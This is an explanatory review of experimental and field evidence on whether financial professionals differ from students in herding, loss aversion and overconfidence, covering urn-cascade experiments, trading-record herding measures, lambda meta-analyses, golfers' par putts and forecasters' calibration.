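In 441 of the 1,647 decisions, a player could follow Bayes' rule only by contradicting their own ball. Professionals did so 49% of the time and students 61%. Counts for the two kinds of urn give a more detailed picture:

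| | Professionals | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Joined a cascade when Bayes' rule favoured it, simple urns | 33 of 48 (69%) | 47 of 52 (90%) |
| Joined a cascade when Bayes' rule favoured it, lopsided urns | 66 of 153 (43%) | 99 of 188 (53%) |
| Cascade decisions that proved wrong, simple urns | 10 of 33 (30%) | 12 of 47 (26%) |
| Cascade decisions that proved wrong, lopsided urns | 8 of 66 (12%) | 25 of 99 (25%) |

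Players in the same session influence one another, so Alevy and colleagues compared whole sessions as well as single decisions. On that stricter test, the overall difference in joining cascades could easily be due to chance. The difference in wrong cascades with the lopsided urns was statistically significant.

Alevy and colleagues think the professionals were better than the students at judging whom to follow. Professionals were more likely to join a cascade when the players before them had a record of following Bayes' rule, while students were not. Between the first three rounds and the last three, professionals' rate of joining wrong cascades fell from 13% to 2%, and their rate of joining correct ones rose from 24% to 46%. Students' rates did not change significantly. But the professionals were no better at avoiding wrong cascades with the simple urns, and their good result with the lopsided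 urns depends on only eight wrong decisions.

Their reluctance to follow was also more reasonable than it appears from the percentages. The calculation for the third player assumes that the first two announced the urn their balls favoured, but professionals in those positions made more errors than students. When Alevy and colleagues allowed for errors in the simple-urn sessions, the probability that the urn was A, after two announcements of A and a private *b*, fell from 67% to 59% for students and 51% for professionals. A professional who trusted the *b* was therefore almost as likely to be right as one who followed. Facing this choice, professionals chose A 54% of the time and students 83%. Over the whole experiment, 75% of the professionals' decisions and 81% of the students' agreed with Bayes' rule, yet the two groups guessed the right urn about equally often.

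The researchers also ran sessions that framed the task as avoiding losses. Professionals began with $25 and lost $4 for a wrong answer, while students began with $6.25 and lost $1. Students with the lopsided urns followed Bayes' rule in 76% of decisions when they stood to lose money and 68% when they stood to gain it. Professionals did so in 68% and 71%, a difference that could easily be chance. Alevy and colleagues take the students' greater care as a sign that losses weighed more heavily on them than gains. However, the two versions differed in payoffs as well as framing. Professionals earned about $40 on average in the gain sessions but kept less than $5 of their stake in the loss sessions.

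Trading style may matter too. Among 28 traders who gave details of their work, those who held positions overnight were much less likely to join a cascade than those who closed everything by the end of the day. Day traders often act as market makers, who stand ready to buy and sell, and several of them may each take part of one large order at the same price. Copying others at a fixed price is then a normal part of their job, which may explain the difference, but 28 people are too few to confirm this.

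### When the price moves

A correct answer in the urn task pays the same however many people have already given it, but a share becomes more expensive as people buy it, which removes the reason to copy. Suppose a share will be worth either $0 or $100, with equal probability, and each trader has a private signal that is right two times in three. The price starts at $50. After the first trader buys, it rises to about $67, because everyone can infer that the first trader had a good signal. If the second trader also has a good signal, the share is worth $80 to them and they should buy. If the second trader has a bad signal, it is worth $50 and they should sell. The price already reflects what earlier trades revealed, so only a trader's own information can make a trade worthwhile.

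Avery and Zemsky showed in 1998 that herding can return when traders are also unsure how much other people know. Traders might not know, for example, whether anything has happened to change the share's value. A run of purchases might then come from well-informed traders or from traders copying one another. The price cannot accurately reflect both possibilities, so poorly informed traders may follow a crowd that knows no more than they do.

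In *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, Cipriani and Guarino (2008) tested financial professionals in a laboratory market under two conditions. In one, the price adjusted to each trade so that nobody should ever herd. In the other, uncertainty about whether an event had occurred made herding possible. Participants decided what to do for each signal they might receive, so the researchers could see directly when someone would make the same trade whatever the signal.

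Professionals seldom herded in the treatment where theory rules out herding. Some were contrarian instead, ignoring their own information to trade against the market, which the theory does not predict either. According to Investment Executive, a Canadian trade newspaper, participants followed their private information in 46% of cases. In 20% they acted on only one of the two possible signals, in 19% they made the same trade on either signal, and in 12% they refused to trade. The newspaper describes the 19% as following the herd, but a contrarian also makes the same trade on either signal, so the rate of herding was probably lower.

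When event uncertainty made herding rational, professionals herded more, though less than theory predicts, and contrarian trading disappeared. In both treatments, some participants chose not to trade despite having useful information, so the price did not reflect what they knew. Only 28% of the participants were traders, while almost half were market analysts and the rest included investment managers and bankers.

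Students behave similarly in this kind of market. *Herd Behavior in a Laboratory Financial Market*, an earlier experiment by Cipriani and Guarino, found the predicted absence of herding, along with some abstention and contrarian trading. In *Herding and Contrarian Behavior in Financial Markets*, Park and Sgroi (2016) report that herding and contrarian behaviour each came mainly from the participants predicted to show it. People in these markets do not seem to have a general tendency to herd.

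Professionals may do better when they can bargain freely. In *Trading by Professional Traders*, Cipriani, De Filippis and colleagues (2020) had groups of eight trade an asset over ten periods. In each period, six of the eight received a correct clue about the next dividend and two received a wrong one, so the group as a whole had enough information to work out the dividend. Prices among professional traders and portfolio managers in London reflected this information better than prices among students. The students did equally well on one reasoning test and slightly better on another, and Cipriani and colleagues suggest that the traders had learned on the job, including how sophisticated their colleagues were.

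### Looking for herds in trading records

Outside the laboratory, researchers can see what investors bought but not what they knew. Many use a measure that Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny published in 1992, which tests whether a group of investors bought or sold the same shares more often than chance would produce:

H(i,t) = |p(i,t) − p(t)| − AF(i,t).

Here p(i,t) is the number of investors who bought share *i* in quarter *t*, divided by the number who either bought or sold it. The average of this proportion across all shares is p(t), and subtracting it allows for quarters in which investors were buying almost everything. AF(i,t) is the average gap that would arise by chance if investors decided independently. Suppose ten funds traded a share, eight bought it, and the average proportion of buyers across all shares was 50%. The gap is 30 percentage points. Ten independent funds would produce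 an average gap of about 12 points, so H is about 18 points.

Real averages are much smaller. Bikhchandani and Sharma report 2.7 points for 341 managers of American pension money between 1985 and 1989, 2.5 for a sample of 274 mutual funds, and 3.4 for nearly all American mutual funds over two decades. If 100 funds traded a typical share, about three more would be on the same side than if they had decided independently. The measure is higher for small companies, about which there is less public information, and in emerging markets. One team found values above 20 for foreign investors in South Korea in 1997, but the team used daily data and had to treat every trade as coming from a different investor, which may have inflated the result.

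The measure counts investors rather than money, so it treats a few enormous purchases the same as a few tiny ones. It also can't show whether the same funds keep herding from one quarter to the next. More fundamentally, it picks up similar trading whatever the reason. Two funds may buy a share because both read the same earnings report, or because both have a policy of buying whatever has recently risen. Fund managers usually can't see each other's holdings of individual shares until much later, so they can't copy those trades as they happen. Bikhchandani and Sharma therefore doubt that much deliberate copying happens in single shares and think it more likely across industries or countries.

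Wermers found that shares that mutual funds had bought together did better over the next six months than shares they had sold together. If the funds had merely been copying a mistake, prices would probably have fallen back, so the funds may have been responding to real information. Researchers can also try to subtract the effect of public news, but they have to decide which news mattered and then measure it. Even a perfect correction would not show whether investors copied to learn, to protect their reputations or to keep up with a benchmark. Asking them why they traded would not settle this either, because self-reports have their own weaknesses.

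Another approach is to estimate a model of informed trading from market data and calculate how often people traded against their own information. Cipriani and Guarino (2015), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, found that an average of 1% of traders were buying with the herd on days with bad news about a share's value, and 2% were selling with it on days with good news. Even so, prices were on average 4% further from fundamental value than they would have been without herding. These figures distinguish copying others from reacting to the same news only if the model describes the market correctly.

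### Analysts and their forecasts

Analysts publish their opinions, so colleagues can easily copy them. Bikhchandani and Sharma describe a study by Welch of about 50,000 recommendations to buy, hold or sell shares, which 226 brokers issued between 1989 and 1994. Analysts moved towards the prevailing consensus and the two most recent changes by other analysts. Recent changes had more influence when they later proved to be good predictors, which suggests that analysts were responding to new information, either by learning from one another or by reading the same news. The consensus had no more influence when it proved right, which suggests that analysts followed it more from a preference for staying with the group than to learn from it.

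Career incentives are a plausible reason for following others, but the evidence conflicts on who feels them most. Hong, Kubik and Solomon studied 8,421 analysts and found that inexperienced ones suffered more for bold forecasts and herded more than experienced colleagues. Yet when Graham examined 237 investment newsletters, those with high reputations were more likely to follow Value Line, the market leader. Career incentives could explain both results if newcomers fear dismissal and established writers fear damaging their reputations. Newsletters with less accurate private information also followed Value Line more, as one would expect if their writers had less to add or wanted to hide how poor their information was.

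Researchers can test numerical forecasts for herding by checking whether they fall above or below the outcome. When an analyst forecasts profits above the consensus, the forecast should turn out too high about as often as too low. If such forecasts are consistently too low, the analyst has probably moved them towards the consensus, whereas consistently high ones show that the analyst has exaggerated the difference, which economists call anti-herding. Shared news alone does not produce either pattern, but an unexpected shock to a whole industry can.

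Results differ between settings. Lobo tested forecasts of a monthly index of American manufacturing and found anti-herding, meaning that forecasters moved away from one another's predictions, possibly because the single best forecaster earns rewards that a fairly accurate one does not. *Do Financial Analysts Herd?* reports strong evidence that analysts who forecast company earnings have the opposite incentive, to stay close to one another. This incentive should make their forecasts bunch more tightly as more analysts cover a company, and mergers between brokerages provided a natural test because they change the number of analysts. *Changes to the Work Environment and Analyst Herding Behavior* (2026) finds strong herding after analysts change employer, but no significant overall effect on accuracy. A copied forecast can be as accurate as the original, but it adds no independent opinion to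 an average.

### Too much following or too little?

Laboratory evidence more often suggests that people follow others too little than too much. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) combined data from 13 cascade experiments. Errors by earlier players can make it sensible to ignore them, as in Chicago, so the study used the data to estimate which choice actually paid best in each situation instead of assuming that earlier players had followed Bayes' rule. Where following others against one's own signal was the better choice, players earned only 53% of the possible payoff, barely more than they would have earned by choosing at random. The estimates already allow for earlier players' mistakes, so distrust of those players can't easily justify the reluctance to follow.

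Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, object that Weizsäcker also estimated the quality of the signals from the data, although the experimenters had set it and told the players what it was. Chance variation in those estimates could make a rational choice look like a mistake. *Excessive Herding in the Laboratory* describes four experiments on how intuitive judgements can lead people to follow others too much. Whether people follow others too much or too little may therefore depend on the task.

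In the Chicago and Maryland experiment, many players seem to have gone with their own ball out of habit. Alevy and colleagues looked at the lopsided-urn cases in which counting balls gave the wrong answer. In those cases, players went with their own ball 74% of the time when Bayes' rule supported it and 69% of the time when Bayes' rule required them to overrule it.

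## Do professionals weigh losses more heavily than gains?

Students in the urn experiment took more care when they stood to lose money, which suggests loss aversion but doesn't measure it. Economists usually measure it by offering people gambles and finding how large a possible gain must be to offset a possible loss.

### From a coin toss to lambda

The number comes from prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979. The theory assumes that people judge an outcome as a gain or loss from some reference point, often what they already have, instead of asking how rich it would leave them. A common version of its value function is:

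- v(x) = x^α if x is a gain
- v(x) = −λ(−x)^β if x is a loss

Lambda (λ) is the weight a person gives a loss relative to an equal gain. A lambda of 1 means the two weigh the same, and anyone with a higher lambda is loss averse. The exponents α and β are usually a little below 1, so each further dollar gained or lost matters less than the one before.

Suppose someone is indifferent between doing nothing and a coin toss that wins $200 or loses $100. If value is linear (both exponents are 1), then ½ × 200 = ½ × λ × 100, so λ is 2.

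The estimate of lambda for the same person changes with the assumptions. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman put the exponents for both gains and losses at 0.88. Winning $200 is then worth only 1.84 times as much as winning $100, and lambda falls to 1.84. People may also treat a 50% chance as less than a half, by different amounts for gains and losses. If the chance of winning counts as 0.42 and the chance of losing as 0.45, lambda is 1.87 with linear value and 1.72 with the 0.88 exponents.

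The problem gets worse if the exponents for gains and losses differ, because lambda then depends on the unit of money. With exponents of 0.8 for gains and 0.9 for losses, the same person has a lambda of 1.10 in dollars and 0.69 in cents. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2021) point out this dependence on scale in *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion*. It disappears if researchers assume the same exponent for both.

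The range of gambles on offer matters too. Researchers often show people dozens of coin-toss gambles, record which ones they accept, and find the lambda that best fits those choices. In 2015 Walasek and Stewart reported that people seemed loss averse when the gains on the list ran higher than the losses, neutral when the ranges were equal, and the reverse of loss averse when the losses ran higher. A $20 loss may look larger when it is the worst on the list than when others reach $40. André and de Langhe objected that the groups had judged different gambles, and reported that lambda did not differ between groups when the analysis included only the gambles everyone had seen. Walasek and colleagues agreed, but replied that the groups had still accepted very different proportions of those common gambles. A lambda estimated from one set of gambles may therefore predict choices from another set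 poorly.

### How large is lambda on average?

For years, the standard estimate was that people weigh losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains. That figure was the median in Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 experiment, in which 25 graduate students from elite universities on the American west coast chose between lotteries without being paid for the results.

The published version of the meta-analysis, *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (2024), combines 607 estimates from 150 articles. The mean lambda is 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true mean lies between 1.820 and 2.102, a range that excludes both 1 and 2.25. If value is linear in money, a person with a lambda of 1.955 would need a potential win of about $196 to accept a coin toss that could lose them $100.

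Lambda varies a lot around that mean. In the 2021 version, the standard deviation between papers is about 0.74, so a lambda of 1.2 in one setting and 2.7 in another would not be unusual. The recorded study features, such as participant type and the form of the value function, explained only 14.4% of the variation between estimates.

The choice between reporting the mean and the median does make a clear difference, because most samples include a few people with very large lambdas, which raise the mean much more than the median. In the 85 cases where researchers reported both, the means averaged 3.47 and the medians 1.71, so the typical person in these studies is much less loss averse than the mean suggests.

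Publication bias is hard to rule out. The most precise estimates of lambda cluster between 1 and 2, while the very high ones tend to be imprecise, as one would expect if journals had rejected imprecise low estimates. Brown and colleagues think the pattern more likely arises because lambda can't fall below zero, which automatically gives low estimates small standard errors. Lambdas in working papers were about 0.27 lower than in published articles, but this difference could be due to chance.

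Walasek, Mullett and Stewart got a much lower average, 1.31, which would mean risking $100 for a chance of winning $131. They used only published experiments in which people chose among gambles with both gains and losses, and whose raw data they could obtain. They excluded studies that tailored each question to the participant's previous answer, because such data did not suit their method. This left 19 estimates from 17 articles. They fitted one model to all of the data, with the same exponent for gains and losses, whereas Brown and colleagues took each article's own estimate, whatever model it used.

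Either the single model or the narrower selection could explain the gap, and nobody has separated their effects. Using a single model removes differences that come only from researchers' assumptions, so 1.31 is the better estimate for people choosing among simple gambles, but it is less informative about other decisions. An earlier meta-analysis by Neumann and Böckenholt of 109 estimates from studies of consumers' brand choices found 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the model.

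None of these averages is specific to professionals. Brown and colleagues sorted their articles into 185 studies, of which 91 drew their participants from universities and only a handful tested financial professionals, managers or entrepreneurs.

### Bankers and fund managers

Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and Paraschiv (2007), in *Loss Aversion Under Prospect Theory*, devised a way to infer the shape of a person's value function from their choices, for both gains and losses, without assuming a formula for it. *Parameter-free measurement of the utility function and loss aversion under prospect theory* (2007), a thesis on portfolio managers, used the same type of method. The managers were loss averse, but the median manager was less so than the median student.

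Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and Kammoun reached a similar result with private bankers and fund managers. On the whole, these professionals behaved as prospect theory predicts, avoiding risk when choosing among gains, taking risks when choosing among losses, and weighing losses more heavily than gains. Their loss aversion was weaker than laboratory studies usually find and models of financial markets usually assume. A substantial minority largely ignored losses and concentrated on what they could win. The group's average lambda doesn't show this difference, which would matter a great deal to a client.

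Where professionals show less loss aversion, some of the difference may be due to selection, since people who hate losing money are unlikely to choose a job in which they will regularly lose it. Measuring people once, after they have joined the profession, can't separate selection from the effect of experience.

### Why frequent checking makes losses worse

Over the past century, American shares returned roughly 8% a year after inflation, while relatively safe assets returned about 1%. Economists call this gap the equity premium puzzle, because investors would have to be implausibly afraid of risk to accept the lower return. In 1995 Benartzi and Thaler proposed that investors are loss averse and also check their investments too often, a combination known as myopic loss aversion. Share prices often fall over a day but rarely over a decade, so someone who checks every day sees far more losses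 than someone who seldom checks.

A bet from Haigh and List (2002), in *Do Professional Traders Exhibit Myopic Loss Aversion?*, shows how this works. The player loses the stake with probability 2/3 and wins two and a half times the stake with probability 1/3. On average the bet gains about 17 cents per dollar. With linear value, one round is worth playing if

1/3 × 2.5 − 2/3 × λ > 0, or λ < 1.25.

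If the player sees only the combined result of three rounds, the possible outcomes for a $1 stake in each round are winning $7.50 (probability 1/27), $4 (6/27) or 50 cents (12/27), and losing $3 (8/27). The three rounds together are worth playing if

(1 × 7.5 + 6 × 4 + 12 × 0.5)/27 − (8 × 3 × λ)/27 > 0, or λ < 1.56.

The chance of seeing a loss falls from 67% for a single round to 30% for a block of three, because one win is enough to cover two losses. A player who weighs losses 1.4 times as heavily as gains (a lambda of 1.4) would refuse the bet one round at a time but accept it in blocks of three.

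Haigh and List offered this bet to 54 traders from the Chicago Board of Trade, the exchange that also supplied the professionals for the urn experiment, and to 64 students at the University of Maryland. They expected the traders to show less myopic loss aversion than the students, or none. Each person received 100 units in each of nine rounds and chose how many to bet. A unit was worth four cents to a trader and one cent to a student. Half of each group bet and learned the result one round at a time. The other half chose a single amount to bet in each of the next three rounds and learned only the combined result. Everyone then played three more rounds with the money they had won.

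| | Results every round | Results every three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Traders, average bet out of 100 | 45.6 | 74.3 |
| Students, average bet out of 100 | 50.9 | 62.5 |
| Traders, share of winnings bet | 39.4% | 59.7% |
| Students, share of winnings bet | 40.9% | 49.3% |

Both groups bet more when they saw results less often, and in the first nine rounds this difference was more than twice as large for traders as for students. Haigh and List conclude that traders are more prone to myopic loss aversion than students. As in the urn experiment, though, the "traders" included clerks and exchange staff.

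A bigger gap also doesn't mean a bigger lambda. In the calculation above, only people with a lambda between 1.25 and 1.56 change their minds when the rounds come in blocks. A group with lambdas of 3 would bet nothing either way and show no gap. Most of the difference between the groups came from traders betting more than students when results were infrequent, which would be surprising if traders especially feared losses. The simple model also predicts that people will bet everything or nothing, but many chose amounts in between, so something besides lambda must have influenced them.

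### An experiment that traders did not know about

In that experiment, people who saw results less often also had fewer chances to change their bets, so either difference could have caused the gap. Larson, List and Metcalfe (2016), in *Can Myopic Loss Aversion Explain the Equity Premium Puzzle?*, varied only how often traders saw results. They worked with Normann, a technology firm, which invited professional currency traders to try a new trading platform. The traders didn't know they were in an experiment.

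Each trader had £1,000,000 of pretend money and ten trading days to buy and sell a fund that tracked the US dollar. They earned £1 of credit on a related platform for every £500 of profit. The average trader earned £1,010, about a third of a week's salary. The researchers randomly assigned some traders to see prices update every second and others to see them update every four hours. Both groups could trade whenever they liked.

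Over the last fifth of the experiment, traders who saw prices every four hours held 36.4% of their portfolios in the fund, a third more than the 27.4% held by those who saw prices every second. The four-hourly group also made 53% higher profits. Years of experience did not significantly change the effect.

The profits are less impressive than they sound because Larson and colleagues designed the fund to rise over time. They made each upward movement slightly larger than the matching movement in the currency, so anyone who held more of the fund could expect to earn more. Extreme gains in one week also raised the fund's average return to 236%, compared with the 17% that past prices had suggested. If the fund had been falling, the same willingness to invest would have lost the traders money.

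The difference in holdings is better evidence, but it has weaknesses too. It appeared only towards the end, which Larson and colleagues attribute to traders having to learn the fund's likely return. Everyone in the Chicago experiment knew the odds, but here a trader who saw a smooth upward line every four hours may have expected a higher return than one who saw the line fluctuate. Traders who expect a higher return will invest more, whether or not they are loss averse. Only 151 of the 342 traders who registered entered the analysis. Larson and colleagues excluded those who never logged in or never made a trade, although a very loss-averse trader might stay out altogether.

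In *Myopic Loss Aversion and Investment Decisions*, Iqbal, Islam and colleagues tested retail traders in a laboratory market and compared their behaviour there with two years of their real transactions. The laboratory behaviour helped predict the real trading but did not fully account for it.

### Putting for par

Professional golfers are highly experienced, play for high stakes and have a reference point on each hole, called par, that should not matter. Par is the number of strokes a professional typically needs to finish the hole. One stroke fewer is a birdie and one more is a bogey. The player who takes the fewest total strokes over 72 holes wins the tournament. Missing a putt usually adds one stroke to that total, whether the putt was for birdie or for par, but missing a par putt feels to the player like a loss on that hole.

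*Is Tiger Woods Loss Averse?* (Pope and Schweitzer, 2011) analysed more than 2.5 million putts by 421 golfers between 2004 and 2009, using laser measurements of where each ball lay. Golfers sank birdie putts about 2 percentage points less often than par putts from the same distance. Pope and Schweitzer think players concentrate harder when a miss would put them over par.

Much of the paper is about other explanations for why golfers make more par putts than birdie putts. A player putting for par has often already putted on that green and learned how the ball rolls. Allowing for earlier putts shrank the gap by between a fifth and a third. Birdie putts might also start from more awkward spots, so the researchers matched 2,828 pairs of par and birdie putts that started within an inch of each other on the same hole in the same round. Golfers made 88.0% of the par putts and 83.5% of the birdie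 putts. But matching by position doesn't account for what a player learned from an earlier putt, so this gap probably overstates the effect of par.

The approach shot is a more serious difficulty, because a player may learn about the green by watching the ball land and roll, and approach shots before par putts tend to be shorter. When Pope and Schweitzer looked only at putts after long approach shots, or adjusted for the length of the approach, the gap fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 points. This was still statistically significant but less than half their main estimate.

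Two other findings support loss aversion. The gap fell from 3.8 percentage points in the first round to 2.1 in the fourth, when players are presumably thinking more about their rivals' scores and less about par. If the gap arose because players had learned about the green from earlier putts, it should be as large in the fourth round as in the first. Golfers also hit birdie putts slightly more softly, as if playing safe. This raised their chance of making the next putt by only about 0.1 percentage points, far too little to make up for the extra misses.

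The golf data show that par affects performance, but they don't provide an estimate of lambda, the weight a player gives to a loss relative to an equal gain. In Pope and Schweitzer's model, a loss-averse player puts more effort into par putts than birdie putts. The gap of 2 percentage points in success rates could come from a large lambda and effort that helps little, or from a small lambda and effort that helps a lot.

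### A preference or a mistake?

If someone dislikes losing money more than they like winning it, refusing a coin toss to win $150 or lose $100 may be a matter of taste, like paying extra for a quiet hotel room. Refusing is a mistake if it conflicts with something else they want or believe.

The golfers come closest to making a clear mistake. They want the lowest total score, which doesn't depend on par. Even if they can't concentrate fully on every putt, they should save their effort for the putts where it helps most, whether those are for birdie, par or bogey.

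The traders are a harder case because the gap in the Chicago experiment could reflect a consistent preference. Someone who hates watching losses has a reason to bet less when forced to watch them. But people with that preference should also want to look less often, and Larson and colleagues note that traders constantly seek more frequent price information. People may also misjudge how bad a loss will feel, and a choice based on that misjudgement is a mistake even if the dislike of losses is not. Kermer and colleagues reported in 2006 that people who lost a small gamble minded less than they had predicted.

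Professionals who manage other people's money must also serve their clients' interests. *Loss Aversion Preferences, Performance, and Career Success of Institutional Investors* reports that more loss-averse fund managers took less risk of large losses but earned lower returns, even after adjustment for risk, and were more likely to have their contracts terminated. This suggests that their caution cost clients money, though more loss-averse managers may also differ from their peers in other ways.

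In a more radical objection, Gal and Rucker argued in 2018 that losses do not generally have more impact than gains, and that inertia explains much of the evidence. In one classic experiment, people given a mug demand more to sell it than others will pay for one. Loss aversion would produce this result, but so would a tendency to leave things alone unless there is a good reason to change them. Inertia could also explain why people refuse the coin toss, since refusing means doing nothing.

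Simonson and Kivetz replied that loss aversion depends on circumstances, but that this is no reason to abandon the idea. In 2020 Mrkva and colleagues reported loss aversion across samples totalling more than 17,000 people. It was weaker among people who knew more about the kind of decision they were making, which fits the milder loss aversion of the bankers and fund managers.

Inertia can't explain every result among professionals. Golfers can't choose to do nothing, because they have to putt. In the currency experiment, doing nothing meant staying in cash for both groups, so inertia alone doesn't explain why those with four-hourly prices bought more of the fund. Inertia better explains high lambdas in studies where people accept or refuse gambles. A banker who turns down a favourable coin toss may dislike losing, or may see no reason to play.

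## How overconfident are professionals?

Overconfidence is easier to judge than loss aversion because researchers can compare people's beliefs with the facts, whereas whether loss aversion is a mistake depends on what a person wants. The word "overconfidence" covers several different errors, and a person can make one without the others. For example, an economist who is 95% sure of a recession that never comes is both too pessimistic and too confident.

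### Three kinds of overconfidence

In *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), Moore and Healy distinguish three kinds of overconfidence. Overestimation is thinking one has done better than one has, like a student who expects five correct answers and gets three. Overplacement is ranking oneself too high relative to others. Overprecision is excessive certainty.

On a quiz, two subtractions measure overestimation and overplacement:

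- overestimation = expected own score − actual own score
- overplacement = (expected own score − expected score of another person) − (actual own score − that person's actual score)

The overplacement formula subtracts the real gap because some people are better than others, and it is no error for them to think so.

Moore and Healy gave 18 ten-question quizzes to 82 people recruited at Carnegie Mellon University. After each quiz, before seeing the answers, participants estimated their own score and that of a randomly chosen earlier participant.

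| | Easy quizzes | Medium quizzes | Hard quizzes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 10 | 8.86 | 5.92 | 0.71 |
| Overestimation | −0.22 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| Overplacement | 0.48 | 0.04 | −1.36 |

On hard quizzes, people overestimated their scores but thought they had done worse than others. On easy quizzes, both errors reversed.

Sensible guessing can produce this pattern. Suppose a student expects everyone to score 5 on a quiz, but it turns out to be hard and everyone scores 1. The student senses that it went badly but can't be certain, so a reasonable estimate of their own score lies between 1 and 5, perhaps at 2. They know even less about how the others did, so their estimate for the others stays closer to 5, perhaps at 3. The student therefore overestimates their own score by one point but wrongly places themselves one point below the others. If the quiz is easy and everyone scores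 9, the same reasoning gives estimates of 8 and 7, so the student underestimates their own score but wrongly places themselves above the others.

People can make either error without being vain. Moore and Healy point out that experienced drivers rate themselves above average, while beginners, who find driving hard, rate themselves below it. So if a survey asked surgeons about a routine operation and most said they were better at it than the average surgeon, that would be weak evidence of conceit.

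Participants were overprecise at every level of difficulty, and the theory that explains the other two errors does not explain this one. They had given a probability for each of the eleven possible scores, so Moore and Healy could find the range of scores that each person was about 90% sure of. These ranges were too narrow, containing the true score only 73% of the time. Overprecision is the form of overconfidence that matters most when a client or a central bank needs to know how far wrong a forecast could be, and most of the evidence on professional forecasts concerns it.

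### Intervals, and the finance chiefs who missed them

The simplest way to test for overprecision is to ask people for ranges. Suppose an analyst gives a range for next year's profits at each of ten companies and is 80% sure of each range. About eight of the ten ranges should contain the true figure, so if only four do, the analyst was too sure.

With only ten companies in the test, luck affects the score. If the companies' results are independent, a perfectly calibrated analyst would score four or fewer out of ten less than once in a hundred tests, but six or fewer about once in eight. If a recession hits all ten companies, even good intervals may miss several results at once.

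*Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013), the best-known study of overconfidence among executives, used 40 quarterly surveys of American finance executives, most of them chief financial officers, from 2001 to 2011. Each executive predicted the return on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, over the next year. They also gave an 80% interval, with a low figure that they saw a one-in-ten chance of the return falling below and a high figure that they saw the same chance of it exceeding. Across more than 13,300 forecasts, the intervals contained the actual return 36% of the time.

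The average interval ran from a loss of 2.7% to a gain of 11.8%, a width of 14.5 percentage points, while the middle 80% of one-year returns between 1950 and 2011 spanned 42.2 points. Returns fell below the intervals about as often as they rose above them, so optimism can't explain the misses. The executives did better over ten years. Their intervals for the average annual return were 9.4 points wide, compared with a historical range of 12.4 points.

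The thirteen thousand forecasts are weaker evidence than they seem, because everyone in a given survey was predicting the same number and the years overlapped. The data cover only about ten separate years of the stock market, two of which included the financial crisis. None of the 280 executives surveyed in early 2008 gave an interval low enough to include the crash that followed, but an interval based on the historical range would have missed it too. Ben-David and colleagues allowed for the overlap and still found a hit rate far below 80%. Even in the calm years from mid-2003 to late 2006, it was only 59%.

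To check whether the executives were simply bad with numbers, one survey asked how many years it would take to turn $1 into $1 million if the money doubled every year. The answer is 20, and 54% of respondents came within a year of it. The others did not give noticeably narrower intervals for the stock market.

Finance chiefs remained overconfident in later surveys. *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) extended the data to 2017 and found a hit rate of only 24% since 2011, although those years contained no crash like that of 2008. The average forecast over the whole period, about 5% a year, was almost exactly right. The paper also cites a study by Inoue, Kato and Yamasaki in which Japanese chief executives had a hit rate of 36% when forecasting one-year returns.

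Predicting the stock market is not part of a finance chief's job, but executives who gave narrow intervals for the market also gave narrow ones for the returns on their own companies' projects. Barrero surveyed American managers about their own firms' sales growth and found that their forecasts were not too optimistic on average, but that they underestimated how much growth would vary.

### Economists and their probability forecasts

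Another way to measure overprecision is to fix the ranges in advance and ask for the probabilities. The Survey of Professional Forecasters, which began in 1968, does this every quarter. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia now runs the survey, and most of the forecasters work at banks, forecasting firms and universities. For inflation, for example, the form lists ranges, or bins, and each forecaster divides 100% among them. In May 2024, the forecasters gave an average probability of 40% to one measure of inflation ending the year between 2.5% and 2.9%.

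Campbell and Moore compared 16,559 of the survey's forecasts with what happened. According to The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024), the forecasters were 53% confident on average but correct only 23% of the time. Some of the bins are only half a percentage point wide, which makes it hard to pick the right one, but the forecasters should have been less confident as a result. When they were 100% confident, they were right about two-thirds of the time. More experienced forecasters were right more often but were also more confident, so they were no better calibrated.

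Del Negro, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reached a more favourable verdict on the same survey in Liberty Street Economics' *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024). He estimated the variance of each forecaster's probabilities, which measures how uncertain the forecaster claimed to be, and compared it with the squared error of the forecast:

ratio = squared forecast error / stated variance.

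A well-calibrated group has an average ratio of 1. For forecasts of growth and inflation made one to two years ahead, the ratio was between 2 and 4. With a ratio of 4, a forecaster who claims a typical error of one percentage point has a typical error of two. For forecasts less than a year ahead, the ratio was below 1, so forecasters were somewhat more accurate than they thought. The long-range estimates are imprecise, and the evidence of overconfidence is clear only for growth at the longest horizons. For inflation, the margins of error always include 1.

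These findings are compatible. Campbell and Moore's headline figures are averages, so strong overconfidence at long horizons can outweigh slight underconfidence at short ones. The studies also score forecasts differently. A forecast that lands just outside the favoured bin counts as a complete miss in a hit rate but adds very little to a squared error.

The two scores can give opposite results, as an extreme example shows. Suppose the bins are half a point wide, and a forecaster puts 53% on one bin and splits the other 47% equally between the bins a full point above and below it. The outcome lands in the favoured bin 23% of the time and in a neighbouring bin the other 77%. By the hit rate, this forecaster is badly overconfident. But if each bin counts as its midpoint, the stated variance is 0.47 × 1² = 0.47 and the average squared error is 0.77 × 0.5² = 0.19. The ratio is 0.4, which indicates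 underconfidence. The scores disagree because the forecaster put too much probability on both the favoured bin and the distant ones.

### The form changes the answer

A forecaster whose view of inflation hasn't changed should express the same uncertainty whatever bins the form provides. In 2014 the survey narrowed its bins for one measure of inflation from one percentage point to half a point. Forecasters needed about eight bins instead of four to express the same view as before, but they used five.

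Knüppel and Pavlova (2026), in *Survey Design and Professional Forecasters*, estimate that this change to the bins alone cut the forecasters' measured uncertainty by about a third. Inflation had not become noticeably more predictable, and stated uncertainty about two other inflation measures, whose bins stayed the same, hardly changed. Some forecasters may think partly in terms of bins, assigning perhaps 65% probability to the middle bin and the rest to its neighbours without fully considering how wide the bins are.

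If the typical stated error shrinks by a third, the stated variance falls by more than half, and the ratio that Del Negro used more than doubles. A redesigned form could therefore make a well-calibrated group appear overconfident by a factor of two.

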